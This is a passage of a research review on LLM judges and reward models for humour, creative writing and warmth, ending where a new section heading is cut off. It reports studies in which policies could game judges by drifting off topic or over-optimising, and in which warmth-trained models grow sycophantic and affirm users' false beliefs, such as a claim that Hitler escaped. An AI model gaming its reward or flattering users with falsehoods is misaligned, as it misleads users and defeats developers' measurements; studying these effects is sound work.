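LLM judges agree with each other more than they agree with people. Ajayi and Mitra had two judges from different developers, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, compare 25,200 pairs of jokes by nine models. The judges picked the same joke in 83 per cent of pairs and ranked the models in nearly the same order. In *HumorGen*, the Llama judge matched the majority of the three volunteers in 35 of 60 pairs (58.3 per cent). A judge guessing at random would do at least that well about one time in eight, though *HumorGen* describes the result as well above chance.

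Part of the gap comes from the choice of pairs. Many of the 25,200 pairs were one-sided, such as GPT-5 against a 7-billion-parameter model. On the 90 close pairs, alpha between the two judges was 0.51, only slightly higher than between people. Two judges that share a blind spot will produce the same ranking, so people may not endorse a ranking even if it stays stable when the judge changes.

*HumorGen* also trained a joke-writing model on such judgements, using DPO on 6,000 preference pairs built with the Llama judge. The same judge rated the model 1128 before DPO and 1124 after, so the labels did not help even by that judge's ratings.

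A Japanese study offers some evidence of what LLM judges reward. The study used oogiri, an improvised comedy game in which players give a funny answer to a set topic. For the topic of a taxi driver who has attained enlightenment, one answer is an offer to make the traffic jam "disappear". In *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, Sakabe, Kim and colleagues (2025) collected answers to 200 topics from two oogiri websites and added answers by language models. Four native Japanese speakers scored each answer from 0 to 4 for funniness and five other qualities, including empathy, which here meant how relatable the answer was.

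| Answer | Funniness | Novelty | Empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most votes on the website | 2.56 | 2.63 | 2.62 |
| Average votes | 1.91 | 2.32 | 2.10 |
| Fewest votes | 1.23 | 2.14 | 1.51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.80 | 2.28 | 2.05 |
| Serious answer by GPT-4.1 | 0.98 | 1.37 | 2.02 |
| Top answer to a different topic | 0.68 | 2.38 | 0.73 |

The answers in the last row had each won the vote on their own topic, but attached to another topic they were the least funny of all, below even answers that were not meant to be jokes. People still rated them more novel than the average contestant's answer. Sakabe and colleagues found that people's funniness scores depended most on empathy, while the LLM judges gave most weight to novelty. A judge that puts novelty first will tend to overrate answers unrelated to the topic, because such answers are easily novel.

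This is a serious weakness in a reward, because a policy trained against such a judge could raise its score by drifting off topic, which is much easier than finding an answer that is both surprising and recognisable. The study compared scores on finished answers and did not train a policy, so it does not show how far a policy would drift.

### Learning another model's taste

A judge might do better with evidence about the person whose taste it should predict. In the party game Cards Against Humanity, one player, the Czar, reads out a sentence with a blank, and the others try to fill it with the card the Czar will find funniest. In *Cross-Model Humor Preference Modeling with Cards Against Humanity*, Winter and Lakhany (2026) used the family edition to test whether one language model could learn another's preferences, with GPT-4o as the Czar and Claude Opus 4.5 as the player.

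The researchers had both models choose between two cards in thousands of combinations, repeating the choices and swapping the order of the cards. They kept the 244 combinations in which the models consistently made opposite choices. They set aside 97 as examples and tested the player on the other 147, with increasing amounts of information.

| What the player received | Matched GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|
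| A request for the funnier card | 0.7% |
| A request for the card the judge would prefer | 19.0% |
| The same request, naming GPT-4o as the judge | 25.9% |
| The 97 examples of GPT-4o's choices | 72.8% |
| The same examples with GPT-4o's reasons | 82.3% |

Examples helped far more than a name. This fits the caption study by Zhou and colleagues, in which describing a person's taste in the prompt had little effect but training on actual choices had a large one. Adding reasons helped further, correcting 24 of the player's wrong choices but making 10 correct ones wrong.

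The improvement may have a simpler explanation, however. The two models disagreed on every test item, so Claude would have scored 99.3 per cent by always choosing the card it liked less. The examples may have taught it little more than to go against its own preference. It could also have learned which cards GPT-4o favoured, since the experiment used only 32 answer cards and each appeared about six times on average in the examples. Winter and Lakhany propose repeating the test with several judges. It would also help to include items on which the models agree and cards that never appear in the examples.

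The experiment did not directly measure human taste, and GPT-4o is probably more consistent than a person. Winter and Lakhany describe another 2026 study, *Cards Against LLMs*, which used games played by people. Models predicted people's choices only modestly better than chance, and agreed with each other more than with people.

### A common standard, or one for each audience

Low agreement between raters could mean that humour is purely a matter of individual taste, in which case a single reward would average over preferences that have little in common. It could also mean that each audience has its own standard, but individual votes are only weakly related to it.

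The results suggest that taste in jokes is partly shared. A model predicted 77 per cent of held-out choices on Humor Arena without knowing who was voting, which would have been impossible if votes reflected only individual taste. In the oogiri study, separately recruited raters ranked the answers with the most, average and fewest votes in the same order as the websites' users had. Different audiences also seem to share some preferences. The paid-rater model did much better than chance on both other datasets, and Tikhonov and Ivanov found that clear punchlines and subverted expectations mattered in all three.

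Frequent disagreement between individuals is compatible with a dependable group average. If two raters' scores correlate at only ρ, the averages of two groups of n raters correlate at

$$\frac{n\rho}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

If the ratings of any two individuals correlate at 0.1, the average ratings of two groups of three would correlate at 0.25, and those of two groups of twenty at 0.69. The panels of three in the *HumorGen* and *HumorRank* studies were therefore too small to reveal such a weak shared standard, even if it existed.

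To decide between the readings, researchers would need several audiences to rate the same jokes, with at least twenty raters from each and some repeat ratings by the same people. The possible explanations predict different results:

| | Two halves of one audience | Two different audiences | Same person, a month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard for everyone | Agree | Agree equally well | Agrees |
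| A standard for each audience | Agree | Agree less | Agrees |
| Individual taste only | Do not agree | Do not agree | Agrees |
| Careless or random votes | Do not agree | Do not agree | Does not agree |

An earlier SemEval contest came close to this in scale. In *SemEval 2021 Task 7*, Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2021) had 20 people aged 18 to 70 rate each of 10,000 short texts for humour and offence. Contestants' systems were good at detecting humour but worse at predicting which texts would divide the raters. Meaney had argued a year earlier that such projects should record who the raters are and group their ratings accordingly instead of averaging them all. Comparing age groups on the same texts would remove the main doubt about the transfer table, where both the jokes and the audience changed.

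## How much of taste can be written down as criteria

The preference model in the SemEval joke contest predicted votes from 17 features described in plain words, such as a clear punchline. If a list like that captured most of what people enjoy, a developer could give it to an LLM judge as a rubric instead of training a reward model on thousands of labels. People can read, debate and correct a rubric, which they cannot do with a reward model's weights. But the judge would miss whatever part of people's taste the list leaves out. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured that part in seven fields: software, mathematics, law, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour.

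Spangher and colleagues collected decisions that people had already made, rather than asking anyone to rate texts. This gave them 42 prediction tasks with 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements. The judgements are verdicts such as conference acceptances, experts' picks such as prizes, or crowd votes such as upvotes on a joke. About 300 million of the judgements are totals of votes, likes and similar reactions, and only 16 million are individually recorded decisions.

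### Three predictors

For each task, the researchers built three models to predict which texts people had preferred. The first uses only what programs can measure, such as whether a software change breaks a test or how a story divides into paragraphs. The second adds written criteria, such as whether a story's rhythm holds when read aloud. An LLM judge scores each text on every criterion, and a trained model combines the scores.

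The third, called the full model, is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the texts and their outcomes, with or without the criteria scores, whichever works better. It is the closest of the three to an ordinary reward model because it can use any pattern in the text, including patterns nobody has named.

The researchers compared the models by AUC, short for "area under the curve". Pick one text that people preferred and one that they did not, both at random. AUC is the chance that the model gives the preferred text the higher score, so guessing earns 0.5 and a perfect model earns 1. The share of predictable preference that the criteria carry is then

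$$\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{criteria}} - 0.5}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{full}} - 0.5}$$

For upvotes on Reddit's joke forum, AUC was 0.634 with programs alone, 0.721 with criteria added and 0.760 for the full model. Chance is 0.5, so programs alone achieve 52 per cent of the full model's improvement over chance (0.134/0.260), and adding criteria raises this to 85 per cent (0.221/0.260). The increase from 52 to 85 per cent is the verifiability gap, the part of preference that people can put into words but a program cannot check. The remaining 15 per cent is the articulability gap, the part that a model can learn from examples but the list of criteria misses.

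### Missed criteria and spurious cues

The articulability gap would look too large if the researchers had missed good criteria, or if the full model had learned cues unrelated to quality.

Four automatic methods were used to find criteria. One prompts a language model with texts and their outcomes to identify what separates the winners from the losers. For predicting upvotes on stories, increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the curve was levelling off at about 0.668.

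They then estimated the value of the criteria they had not found, with a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have yet to catch. If nearly everything in the latest catch is familiar, few species can be left. Suppose the last round of proposals raised AUC by G, and a share μ of those proposals were new. The remaining criteria should then add at most about

$$G \cdot \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

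With a gain of 0.01 and 40 per cent new proposals, the limit on further gains is 0.007. This limit assumes that a search finds the most valuable criteria first. The researchers checked it by cutting their searches short and looking at what the later rounds added, and the limit held in all 30 checks. For joke upvotes the limit was 0.022, too little to close the gap of 0.039. For the BBC's most-read articles it was 0.065, more than the gap of 0.045, so better criteria might remove that gap. The search drew on published guides and community rules, but no expert wrote a rubric for the study, and an experienced editor might know criteria that an automatic search would never propose.

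Spurious cues are harder to deal with. A full model might pick up on traces of when someone posted a story, or on notices that a forum's software adds to certain posts. The researchers scrambled texts to see whether the model could still predict the outcome, looked for words that revealed the outcome, and had a language model review suspicious features. To test these checks, they planted a footnote mark on 55 per cent of the popular jokes and 15 per cent of the others, and the checks detected it. They deleted cues from the texts where they could. Where they couldn't, they compared only texts that shared a cue, or subtracted the part of the model's score that the cues could predict.

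Subtracting the effect of 70 cues lowered the full model's AUC on story upvotes from 0.792 to 0.737, still well above the criteria model's 0.665. But the full model stayed ahead in only three of the 13 tasks tested this way: story upvotes, citations of academic papers, and one task on public comments about US regulations. On jokes, its AUC fell from 0.747 to 0.641, far below the criteria model's. Spangher and colleagues regard the other ten results as uninformative, because the subtraction also removes real quality that goes along with a cue, as when the better stories are also longer. That is a fair point, but the gaps for stories and citations are still much better supported than most of the others. On jokes, the criteria may account for even more than 85 per cent.

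### Results by field

The table shows one task from each field. The last two columns give shares of the full model's lead over chance.

| Task | AUC, programs | AUC, with criteria | AUC, full model | Share, programs | Share, with criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes on programming answers | 0.638 | 0.710 | 0.728 | 61% | 92% |
| Agency replied to a public comment | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 64% | 88% |
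| BBC most-read articles | 0.672 | 0.778 | 0.823 | 53% | 86% |
| Votes on jokes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 52% | 85% |
| Votes on maths answers | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 40% | 74% |
| Citations of academic papers | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 50% | 58% |
| Votes on stories | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 37% | 57% |

Over each field as a whole, criteria captured at least 85 per cent of predictable preference in software, mathematics, law and journalism. The loss was largest in fiction and academic peer review, at 34 to 39 per cent.

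Two people read texts that the full model rated much higher than the criteria model did, and described what the texts had in common. They most often mentioned clear writing, a twist or surprise, and novelty. A criterion for novelty can fail even though everyone knows the word, because an LLM judge scoring "originality" is given one story at a time. The full model has trained on thousands of stories from the same forum and may have learned which ideas are overused there.

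Experts' picks were the easiest to reduce to criteria and crowd votes the hardest, and gaps tended to be larger where more people took part in each decision. An annual list of the best very short stories showed no gap, but the full model scored only 0.593 on that list, so there was little predictable preference for the criteria to miss. Spangher and colleagues connect the pattern to the sociologist Harry Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, meaning norms that a group shares and keeps changing without spelling them out. None of the 42 tasks involved ratings of chat answers, but if the pattern holds for chat models, the preferences behind a reward model would be hard to write down as rubrics, because they usually come from a crowd of raters.

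### Why criteria can predict jokes that people disagree about

Written criteria accounted for 85 per cent of predictable preference in the median humour task, although the researchers had expected humour to be one of the hardest fields to put into words. Programs accounted for only 30 per cent. The share of preference that people can state but cannot check automatically was larger in humour than in any other field.

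This is compatible with the low agreement between individual raters of jokes, because the measure leaves out individual taste in two ways. Vote totals average over many voters, and the formula counts only the part of the total that the full model can predict. The full model's AUC of 0.760 means it scores the less popular joke higher in 24 per cent of pairs, and the formula does not count those errors against the criteria.

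The criteria model's lead over chance is 85 per cent of the full model's (0.221 against 0.260), but this share does not measure how far people agree. If a coin toss replaced the real outcome for half of the jokes and the two models stayed the same, both leads would halve, to about 0.111 and 0.130. The outcomes would be much less predictable, but the share would still be 85 per cent. The share also describes only the audience that voted, and Reddit's votes were a poor guide to what other audiences found funny.

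Some of the taste also lies in the judge rather than in the written criteria. The two strongest criteria for jokes were "misdirection/reveal" and "virality/shareability", with AUCs of 0.607 and 0.613 when each was used alone. Misdirection is a recognisable part of how jokes work, but shareability is a forecast of popularity, which an LLM judge can score only by using information it already has about which jokes spread. Spangher and colleagues accept that what can be articulated depends on who reads the criteria. A person with the same list might predict the votes much less well.

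### Which texts each model selects

A gap in AUC matters to a developer if it changes which answer is ranked first. The researchers tested this first on texts that people had written and judged. For 73 per cent of 523 writing prompts, the full model's top-ranked story was one that readers had favoured, compared with 67 per cent for the criteria model and 54 per cent for a random choice. The full model did better than the criteria model in 13 of 16 tasks, though the joke task had only ten groups of texts.

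The researchers then tested the models on generated texts, which had no votes. For each prompt, three language models wrote 18 candidates under six instructions, and the researchers added texts by people. For one prompt, about a necromancer, the criteria model's top choice was a scene between a master and an apprentice that had top marks for rising tension and payoff and none for voice. The full model's top choice was a quiet first-person account with the opposite marks. Each model ranked the other's choice about tenth out of 22.

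On average, the full model ranked the criteria model's top joke 18 percentile points above the average candidate, while the criteria model ranked the full model's top joke 23 points above it. Stories showed a similar difference, and answers to maths questions showed none. Spangher and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, suggesting that selecting by stated criteria loses the unstated part of preference. They explain that the full model captures most of what the criteria measure, while the criteria model cannot capture the unstated part.

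That explanation is not enough by itself. If the full score were the criteria score plus an independent part, both normally distributed, each model's favourite would rank equally high with the other model, because the correlation between the two scores is the same in either direction. Something else about the scores must produce the difference, which is small.

Another of the study's results may favour the criteria model. People had written only 8 per cent of the candidate jokes, but the criteria model ranked a human-written joke first in 44 per cent of cases, compared with 23 per cent for the full model. If readers find the human jokes funnier, the criteria model's selections were better. The study did not test this with readers or train a policy against either model, so it does not show that a written rubric would cause more over-optimisation than a trained reward model.

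An earlier version of the test, which drew 16 candidates per prompt from a single language model, failed. A third of the criteria gave every candidate the same score. The scores of two separately trained text models had a correlation of 0.89 across prompts but only 0.21 among candidates for the same prompt. Best-of-n sampling requires choosing the best of several similar drafts, which is much harder than telling good texts from bad ones in a mixed collection.

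### Two benchmarks for creative writing

Two other studies asked how well reward models judge creative writing, and at first sight they contradict each other.

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,200 English and 600 Chinese preference pairs. Twenty language models wrote the texts, which range from poems and stories to speeches and advertisements. An automatic filter removed texts with serious errors. Eleven annotators with eight hours of training then scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. A pair entered the set only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the winner and the scores differed by at least a point. These steps were meant to leave only differences in creativity, style and emotional effect.

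Four ordinary reward models averaged 52.7 per cent accuracy on these pairs, barely better than guessing. Fourteen prompted LLM judges averaged 53.9 per cent. A reasoning reward model, which writes out an analysis before its verdict, reached 81.8 per cent in English. Ying and colleagues conclude that judging subjective quality may require intermediate reasoning.

Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) found nearly the reverse in *LitBench*. They took stories from a Reddit writing-prompt forum and paired those that shared a prompt but had different numbers of upvotes. Earlier stories have longer to collect votes, so they used only pairs in which the winner was posted later than the loser. The winner also needed at least 10 upvotes and a clear lead. They then removed pairs until the shorter story won as often as the longer one.

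Filtering the pairs improved accuracy more than adding more of them. A small reward model trained on 395,000 pairs without the rule about posting times levelled off at 65 per cent accuracy. Trained on 1.03 million pairs with that rule but no correction for length, it reached 70 per cent but strongly favoured longer stories. The final training set had only 43,827 pairs. Two models trained on this set, an ordinary reward model and a language model that answered just "A" or "B", both reached 78 per cent on newer stories. A language model trained to explain its choice before answering reached 72 per cent, and the best prompted judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 73 per cent.

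### Training data, tasks and reasoning

The conflict mostly disappears when the two studies stand side by side.

| | WritingPreferenceBench | LitBench |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | Many genres, by language models | Short stories, by Reddit users |
| Source of labels | Trained annotators with a rubric | Reddit voters |
| Ordinary reward models | 52.7% on average, not trained for this task | 78%, trained on similar pairs |
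| Reasoning reward models | 50–82%, not trained for this task | 72%, trained on similar pairs |
| Prompted LLM judges | 53.9% on average, 68.7% at best | 73% at best |

The ordinary reward models in the two studies differ most in their training. Ying and colleagues used four existing models, one of them built to judge mathematics. Fein and colleagues trained theirs on tens of thousands of pairs of the same kind as the test. The 52.7 per cent therefore shows that a general reward model has learned little about creative writing, not that a single number is the wrong form for a score.

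The case for reasoning is also weaker than it looks from the 81.8 per cent score, which comes from one model in one language. The other two reasoning reward models scored 57 and 62.5 per cent in English, and the best ordinary reward model scored 62.6. Across both languages, the three reasoning models averaged about 65 per cent. Among prompted judges, reasoning made no consistent difference, and OpenAI's o3 scored only 48 per cent in English.

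The data also have flaws. The winning English texts averaged 1,450 words and the losing ones 840, so length was not really equal, and a model that scored longer texts higher could have benefited. Two of the ordinary reward models also have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres. This looks like a copying error, though leaving one out would raise the average by less than a point.

A model's accuracy depends more on how it learns to reason than on whether it reasons. In Fein and colleagues' study, the model that explained its choices had learned by imitating explanations from GPT-4.1. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared this approach with reinforcement learning on similar story pairs. A 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 60.0 per cent before training, 64.7 per cent when trained to imitate a larger model's reasoning,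 and 83.2 per cent when trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts.

The source of the labels may explain some of the remaining difference. Annotators who have practised with a rubric probably decide partly by its criteria, which would help a judge that works through criteria predict their choices. Reddit voters follow no rubric, and their votes on stories were the hardest to reduce to criteria of all the fields in the table above. Experts and the public can also want different things. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), 28 writers with postgraduate training competed with three language models at imitating well-known authors. When the models worked only from prompts, expert judges preferred the human writing in 82.7 per cent of comparisons. After the models were fine-tuned on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the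 models' writing 62 per cent of the time. Lay judges preferred the models' writing in both cases.

### From judging stories to improving them

High accuracy on old stories does not guarantee useful choices among new ones. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and used their best reward model to pick the highest and lowest scoring. They showed these pairs to 46 online workers, with 10 to 13 judging each pair. The workers chose the highest-scoring story 57 per cent of the time and the lowest-scoring story 41 per cent.

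A result of 57 per cent is weak for a comparison between the two extremes of 64 drafts. It is not directly comparable with the 78 per cent on Reddit stories, because individual choices are noisier than vote totals. The drafts may also have been too alike for the reward model to rank, as in the failed test with 16 candidates. Still, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on the same pairs, so the reward model had learned something from votes that also applied to these drafts.

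Raychev and colleagues trained policies against such judges. They first trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on the Reddit votes, and it agreed with 79 per cent of held-out votes. They then trained smaller judges on its labels, some to give only a verdict and others to reason first. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often at every size. Yet in seven of eight settings, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached a higher peak gold rating. The average difference at the peak was 126 rating points, equivalent to winning about 67 per cent of comparisons. After their peak, policies trained with reasoning judges lost 130 points on average, compared with 60 for those trained with verdict-only judges.

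Higher accuracy did not always produce a better policy, even among judges of the same kind. An earlier checkpoint of a reasoning judge, which matched 79.2 per cent of the gold labels, trained a better policy than a later one that matched 82.3 per cent. A developer who chose between them by accuracy on a fixed test would have picked the worse one for training.

These comparisons do not show that reasoning is harmful, because the two kinds of judge also learned by different methods. The gold judge was a verdict-only model from the same family, so it may have favoured policies trained by judges like itself. When the researchers had another language model compare the best outputs, it chose those from the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split. In one setting, 94 per cent of the stories from the verdict-only side's best policy began with the same opening line. The gold judge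 still rated that policy highly, and no human readers compared its stories with the others.

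## Training models to sound warm

Warmth is much easier to specify than a good story. A page of instructions is enough for a language model to turn a plain answer into a friendly one. But an answer can become less accurate as it becomes warmer, and a score for warmth alone would not measure the loss of accuracy. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) measured that loss in five models.

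They fine-tuned the models, which means training them to imitate example answers, and did not optimise them against a reward model. The study therefore does not show over-optimisation, but it does show that rewarding warmth can reduce accuracy in a way the reward does not measure. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found a related problem with reinforcement learning in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, where rewarding a model for simulated users' reactions made it take everyone's side more readily.

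### Measuring warmth and rewriting the answers

Ibrahim and colleagues defined a model's warmth as the degree to which its answers lead users to infer good intentions. They measured it with SocioT Warmth, a score computed with GPT-2, an early language model. The score compares how probable a text is after a friendly opening and after a distant one. In outline,

$$W(y) = \log P(y \mid \text{“My friend said”}) - \log P(y \mid \text{“The stranger said”})$$

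The full version also uses mentors, lovers and idols on one side and enemies, examiners and dictators on the other. The formula has no term for truth, so a comforting statement can score just as high when it is false.

The training data came from ShareGPT, a public collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers took 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 answers, balanced between factual questions, advice, creative and technical requests, refusals and everything else. GPT-4o rewrote each answer in the voice of the user's closest and most supportive friend, with empathy, reassurance and an inclusive "we". The researchers told it to keep every fact unchanged and add little length. They compared 50 of the rewritten answers with the originals.

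The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral-Small, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and GPT-4o. Warmth scores rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so they compared each original model with the version fine-tuned for two passes. Human raters also found the fine-tuned versions warmer.

### Error rates by task

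All four tests had answers that a judge could mark right or wrong.

| Test | Subject | Questions | Rise in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 500 | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 500 | 8.4 points |
| MASK Disinformation | Conspiracy theories and false information | 125 | 5.4 points |
| TriviaQA | General facts | 500 | 4.9 points |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 per cent across the tests. After warmth training, error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, adjusting for test and model. The researchers also repeated the questions with added remarks about the user's mood, relationship with the model or reasons for asking, and with and without a false belief stated by the user. They analysed 439,792 answers in total, using GPT-4o as the judge.

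The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* describes an exchange about whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. The original model replied that he had killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm version invited the user to explore the intriguing history together, said many people believe he did escape, and cited declassified American documents in support.

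The paper's abstract puts the rise in errors at 10 to 30 percentage points, which is more than the average for any of the four tests. That range fits particular models under particular conditions. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, give the rise for each model, in percentage points:

| | Plain question | User is sad | User states a false belief | Both |
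|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Llama 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

A press release by Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) describes the warm models as "up to 30% less accurate", but the paper's figures are in percentage points. In the worst case in the table, Qwen's accuracy fell by 27.5 percentage points, from 76.8 to 49.3 per cent. This was a 36 per cent loss relative to its original accuracy, and its error rate more than doubled.

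### Sadness and false beliefs

Of all the added remarks, expressions of sadness had the largest effect, widening the average gap between warm and original models from 7.4 to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no clear difference, and admiration for the model narrowed the gap to 5.2 points. The table shows that sadness widened the gap in the two Llama models and Qwen but narrowed it in Mistral-Small and GPT-4o, so a developer could not assume that another model would respond to sad users in the same way.

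When users stated a false belief, the original models got about a quarter of the questions wrong, and the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher. Ibrahim and colleagues also express this increase in relative terms, reporting that the warm models were about 40 per cent more likely to affirm false beliefs.

Warm training made the models more sycophantic, but most of those 11 points did not depend on the user stating a false belief. In the preprint's analysis, the warm models made 7.6 points more errors even when the user stated no belief, and a false belief added 3.4 points to the gap.

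### What the controls rule out

A general loss of ability does not explain the errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and on GSM8K, a set of maths problems, except that Llama 8B scored 8.6 points lower on MMLU. Warm and original models also refused harmful requests at similar rates. A developer who ran only these standard tests would have seen little wrong with most of the warm models.

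Answer length explains little of the rise in errors either. Warm answers were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the rise from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

In the most informative control, the researchers trained Qwen, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations, with the answers rewritten in a direct, concise and unemotional "cold" style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below, and were lower than the warm models' in every condition. When the user was sad, cold Qwen lost 0.6 points of accuracy, compared with 20.8 for warm Qwen. Fine-tuning on these conversations therefore does not always harm accuracy, and the style of the answers matters. But the cold style was more direct as well as less warm, and directness may help a model commit to a correction.

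Prompting models to be warm, without training them, had weaker and less consistent effects. According to the preprint, the prompt made Llama 70B 4.4 points more accurate on plain questions and Qwen 4.1 points less accurate. When the user was both sad and mistaken, the prompt lowered accuracy in both models, by 3.7 points for Llama and 10.3 for Qwen.

The scoring of refusals may slightly exaggerate the gap. The error rates exclude refusals, except on the conspiracy questions, where a refusal counted as correct. The original Llama 70B declined to answer 633 medical questions, while the warm version declined 50. If the original model tended to decline harder questions, excluding them made it look more accurate.

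### Why warmth might cost accuracy

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that comfort and agreement go together in human writing. People soften hard truths and tell white lies to protect a relationship, so a model that learns to write like a close friend may also learn to avoid contradiction. They also raise the possibility that human raters reward warmth over correctness during preference training, and that fine-tuning then strengthens a link the model has already learned.

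The rewriting could also be responsible. A check of 50 answers could easily miss an uncommon fault. Even if all 50 were perfect, as many as 6 per cent of the 3,667 answers, or about 220, could be faulty. However, the researchers made the cold answers by removing the warmth from the warm ones. Factual mistakes introduced by the first rewriting would mostly have survived the second, yet the cold models performed no worse. A more plausible fault is that GPT-4o, under instructions to validate the user's feelings, sometimes weakened a correction while keeping its facts. The cold rewriting would have removed that softening.

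There is some evidence that warmth and sycophancy are linked inside models. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, looked for directions in the internal activity of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that correspond to each trait. Pushing the activity away from sycophancy lowered the sycophancy score from 85 to 46 per cent, but also the warmth score from 61.5 to 26.5 per cent. When the researchers separated the two directions mathematically and pushed towards warmth at the same time, warmth recovered to 43 per cent and sycophancy was 51.5 per cent.

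Warmth and sycophancy therefore overlap in this model but are partly separable. The link was not equally strong in both directions, since pushing towards warmth alone left sycophancy almost unchanged, perhaps because sycophancy was already high. Language models wrote the examples used to find the warmth direction, so some of the overlap may come from how those examples associate warmth with agreement.

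### The missing neutral control

The study did not include a model trained on the original ShareGPT answers in their ordinary tone. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added this comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the training set with 15,870 conversations and fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters, once on the unedited answers and once on warm versions. The table averages their results on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA.

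| Change in accuracy | Unedited answers | Warm answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | −4.3 points | −6.0 points |
| Qwen3 | −5.7 points | −6.3 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −9.0 points | −5.3 points |
| Average | −6.3 points | −5.9 points |

On average, training on the unedited answers reduced accuracy as much as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between long, casual conversations and short test questions. If the same happened in the original study, some of the rise in errors on plain questions came from the training data rather than from warmth.

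This criticism does not explain everything. The cold models learned from the same conversations without comparable harm. A mismatch between training and test questions should also hurt answers to sad and neutral users about equally, yet in three of the five original models the gap at least doubled when the user was sad. Shi and colleagues also used only small models and ten times as many conversations. Training the original five models on the unedited answers and testing them with the same sad remarks would settle the matter.

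Shi and colleagues also question the warmth score. People rated the empathy of different answers to the same question, and SocioT Warmth picked the answer they found more empathetic in only 31 per cent of comparisons, against 78 per cent for GPT-4o. Warmth and empathy differ, and the human ratings in the original study support its claim that the trained models sounded warmer. But a developer who used this score as a reward would be optimising a poor proxy for empathy and ignoring accuracy.

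### Training for warmth and accuracy together

A model can sound warmer in some answers than in others. Shi and colleagues built a second training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the test questions, and they matched the tone of each answer to its subject. Answers about maths, logic and law were direct, corrections of mistaken users were firm, medical and safety answers were professional, and only emotional support was warm. For comparison, they made a version in which every answer was warm.

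Uniformly warm answers lowered all three models' scores on a test of honesty under pressure, by 9 to 23 points. With the varied tone, one model gained 20 points and the other two lost 6 and 8. This is evidence, from a paper that defends empathy, that uniform warmth reduces honesty under pressure, although the data again lacked a version in an ordinary tone. However, uniform warmth gave the highest empathy score in 17 of 18 comparisons. Neither version eliminated sycophancy, and Llama still chose the sycophantic answer more than 90 per cent of the time.

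Another approach is to train on examples of warm disagreement. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using replies by skilled therapists. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) found that training on warm, calming replies to disagreeable users kept models warm and made them better at refusing harmful requests.

Current models show the same tension when developers correct for sycophancy. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user pressure eight models over five messages. An LLM judge scored separately whether the model gave in or flattered the user, and whether it acknowledged the user's feelings without distorting them. They compared an ordinary system prompt with one that put accuracy first and, on four models, a third written for both aims. The table gives failure rates for two of those four.

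| | Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophancy | Gemini 3.8 Flash, feelings | GPT-6 Astra, sycophancy | GPT-6 Astra, feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Both aims | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | at most 0.9% |

A developer who measured only sycophancy would choose the accuracy prompt and release a much colder model. Relying on a warmth score would lead to the opposite problem, a friendlier model that makes more errors. The prompt written for both aims avoided most of the coldness, but it left 5 to 18 points more sycophancy than the accuracy prompt on all four models. Pulipaka and colleagues also tuned it by hand against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well on conversations unlike those in their test.

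## Rewarding empathy with simulated users and rubrics

To reward empathy and not just a warm tone, developers have to decide whose judgement to trust. They can seldom ask the person in distress, and onlookers have to guess what that person needed. A language model can rate thousands of replies an hour, but its ratings are only predictions of what people would feel. Recent training schemes rely mostly on language models, so their success depends heavily on how accurate those predictions are.

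### How people rate empathy from an AI

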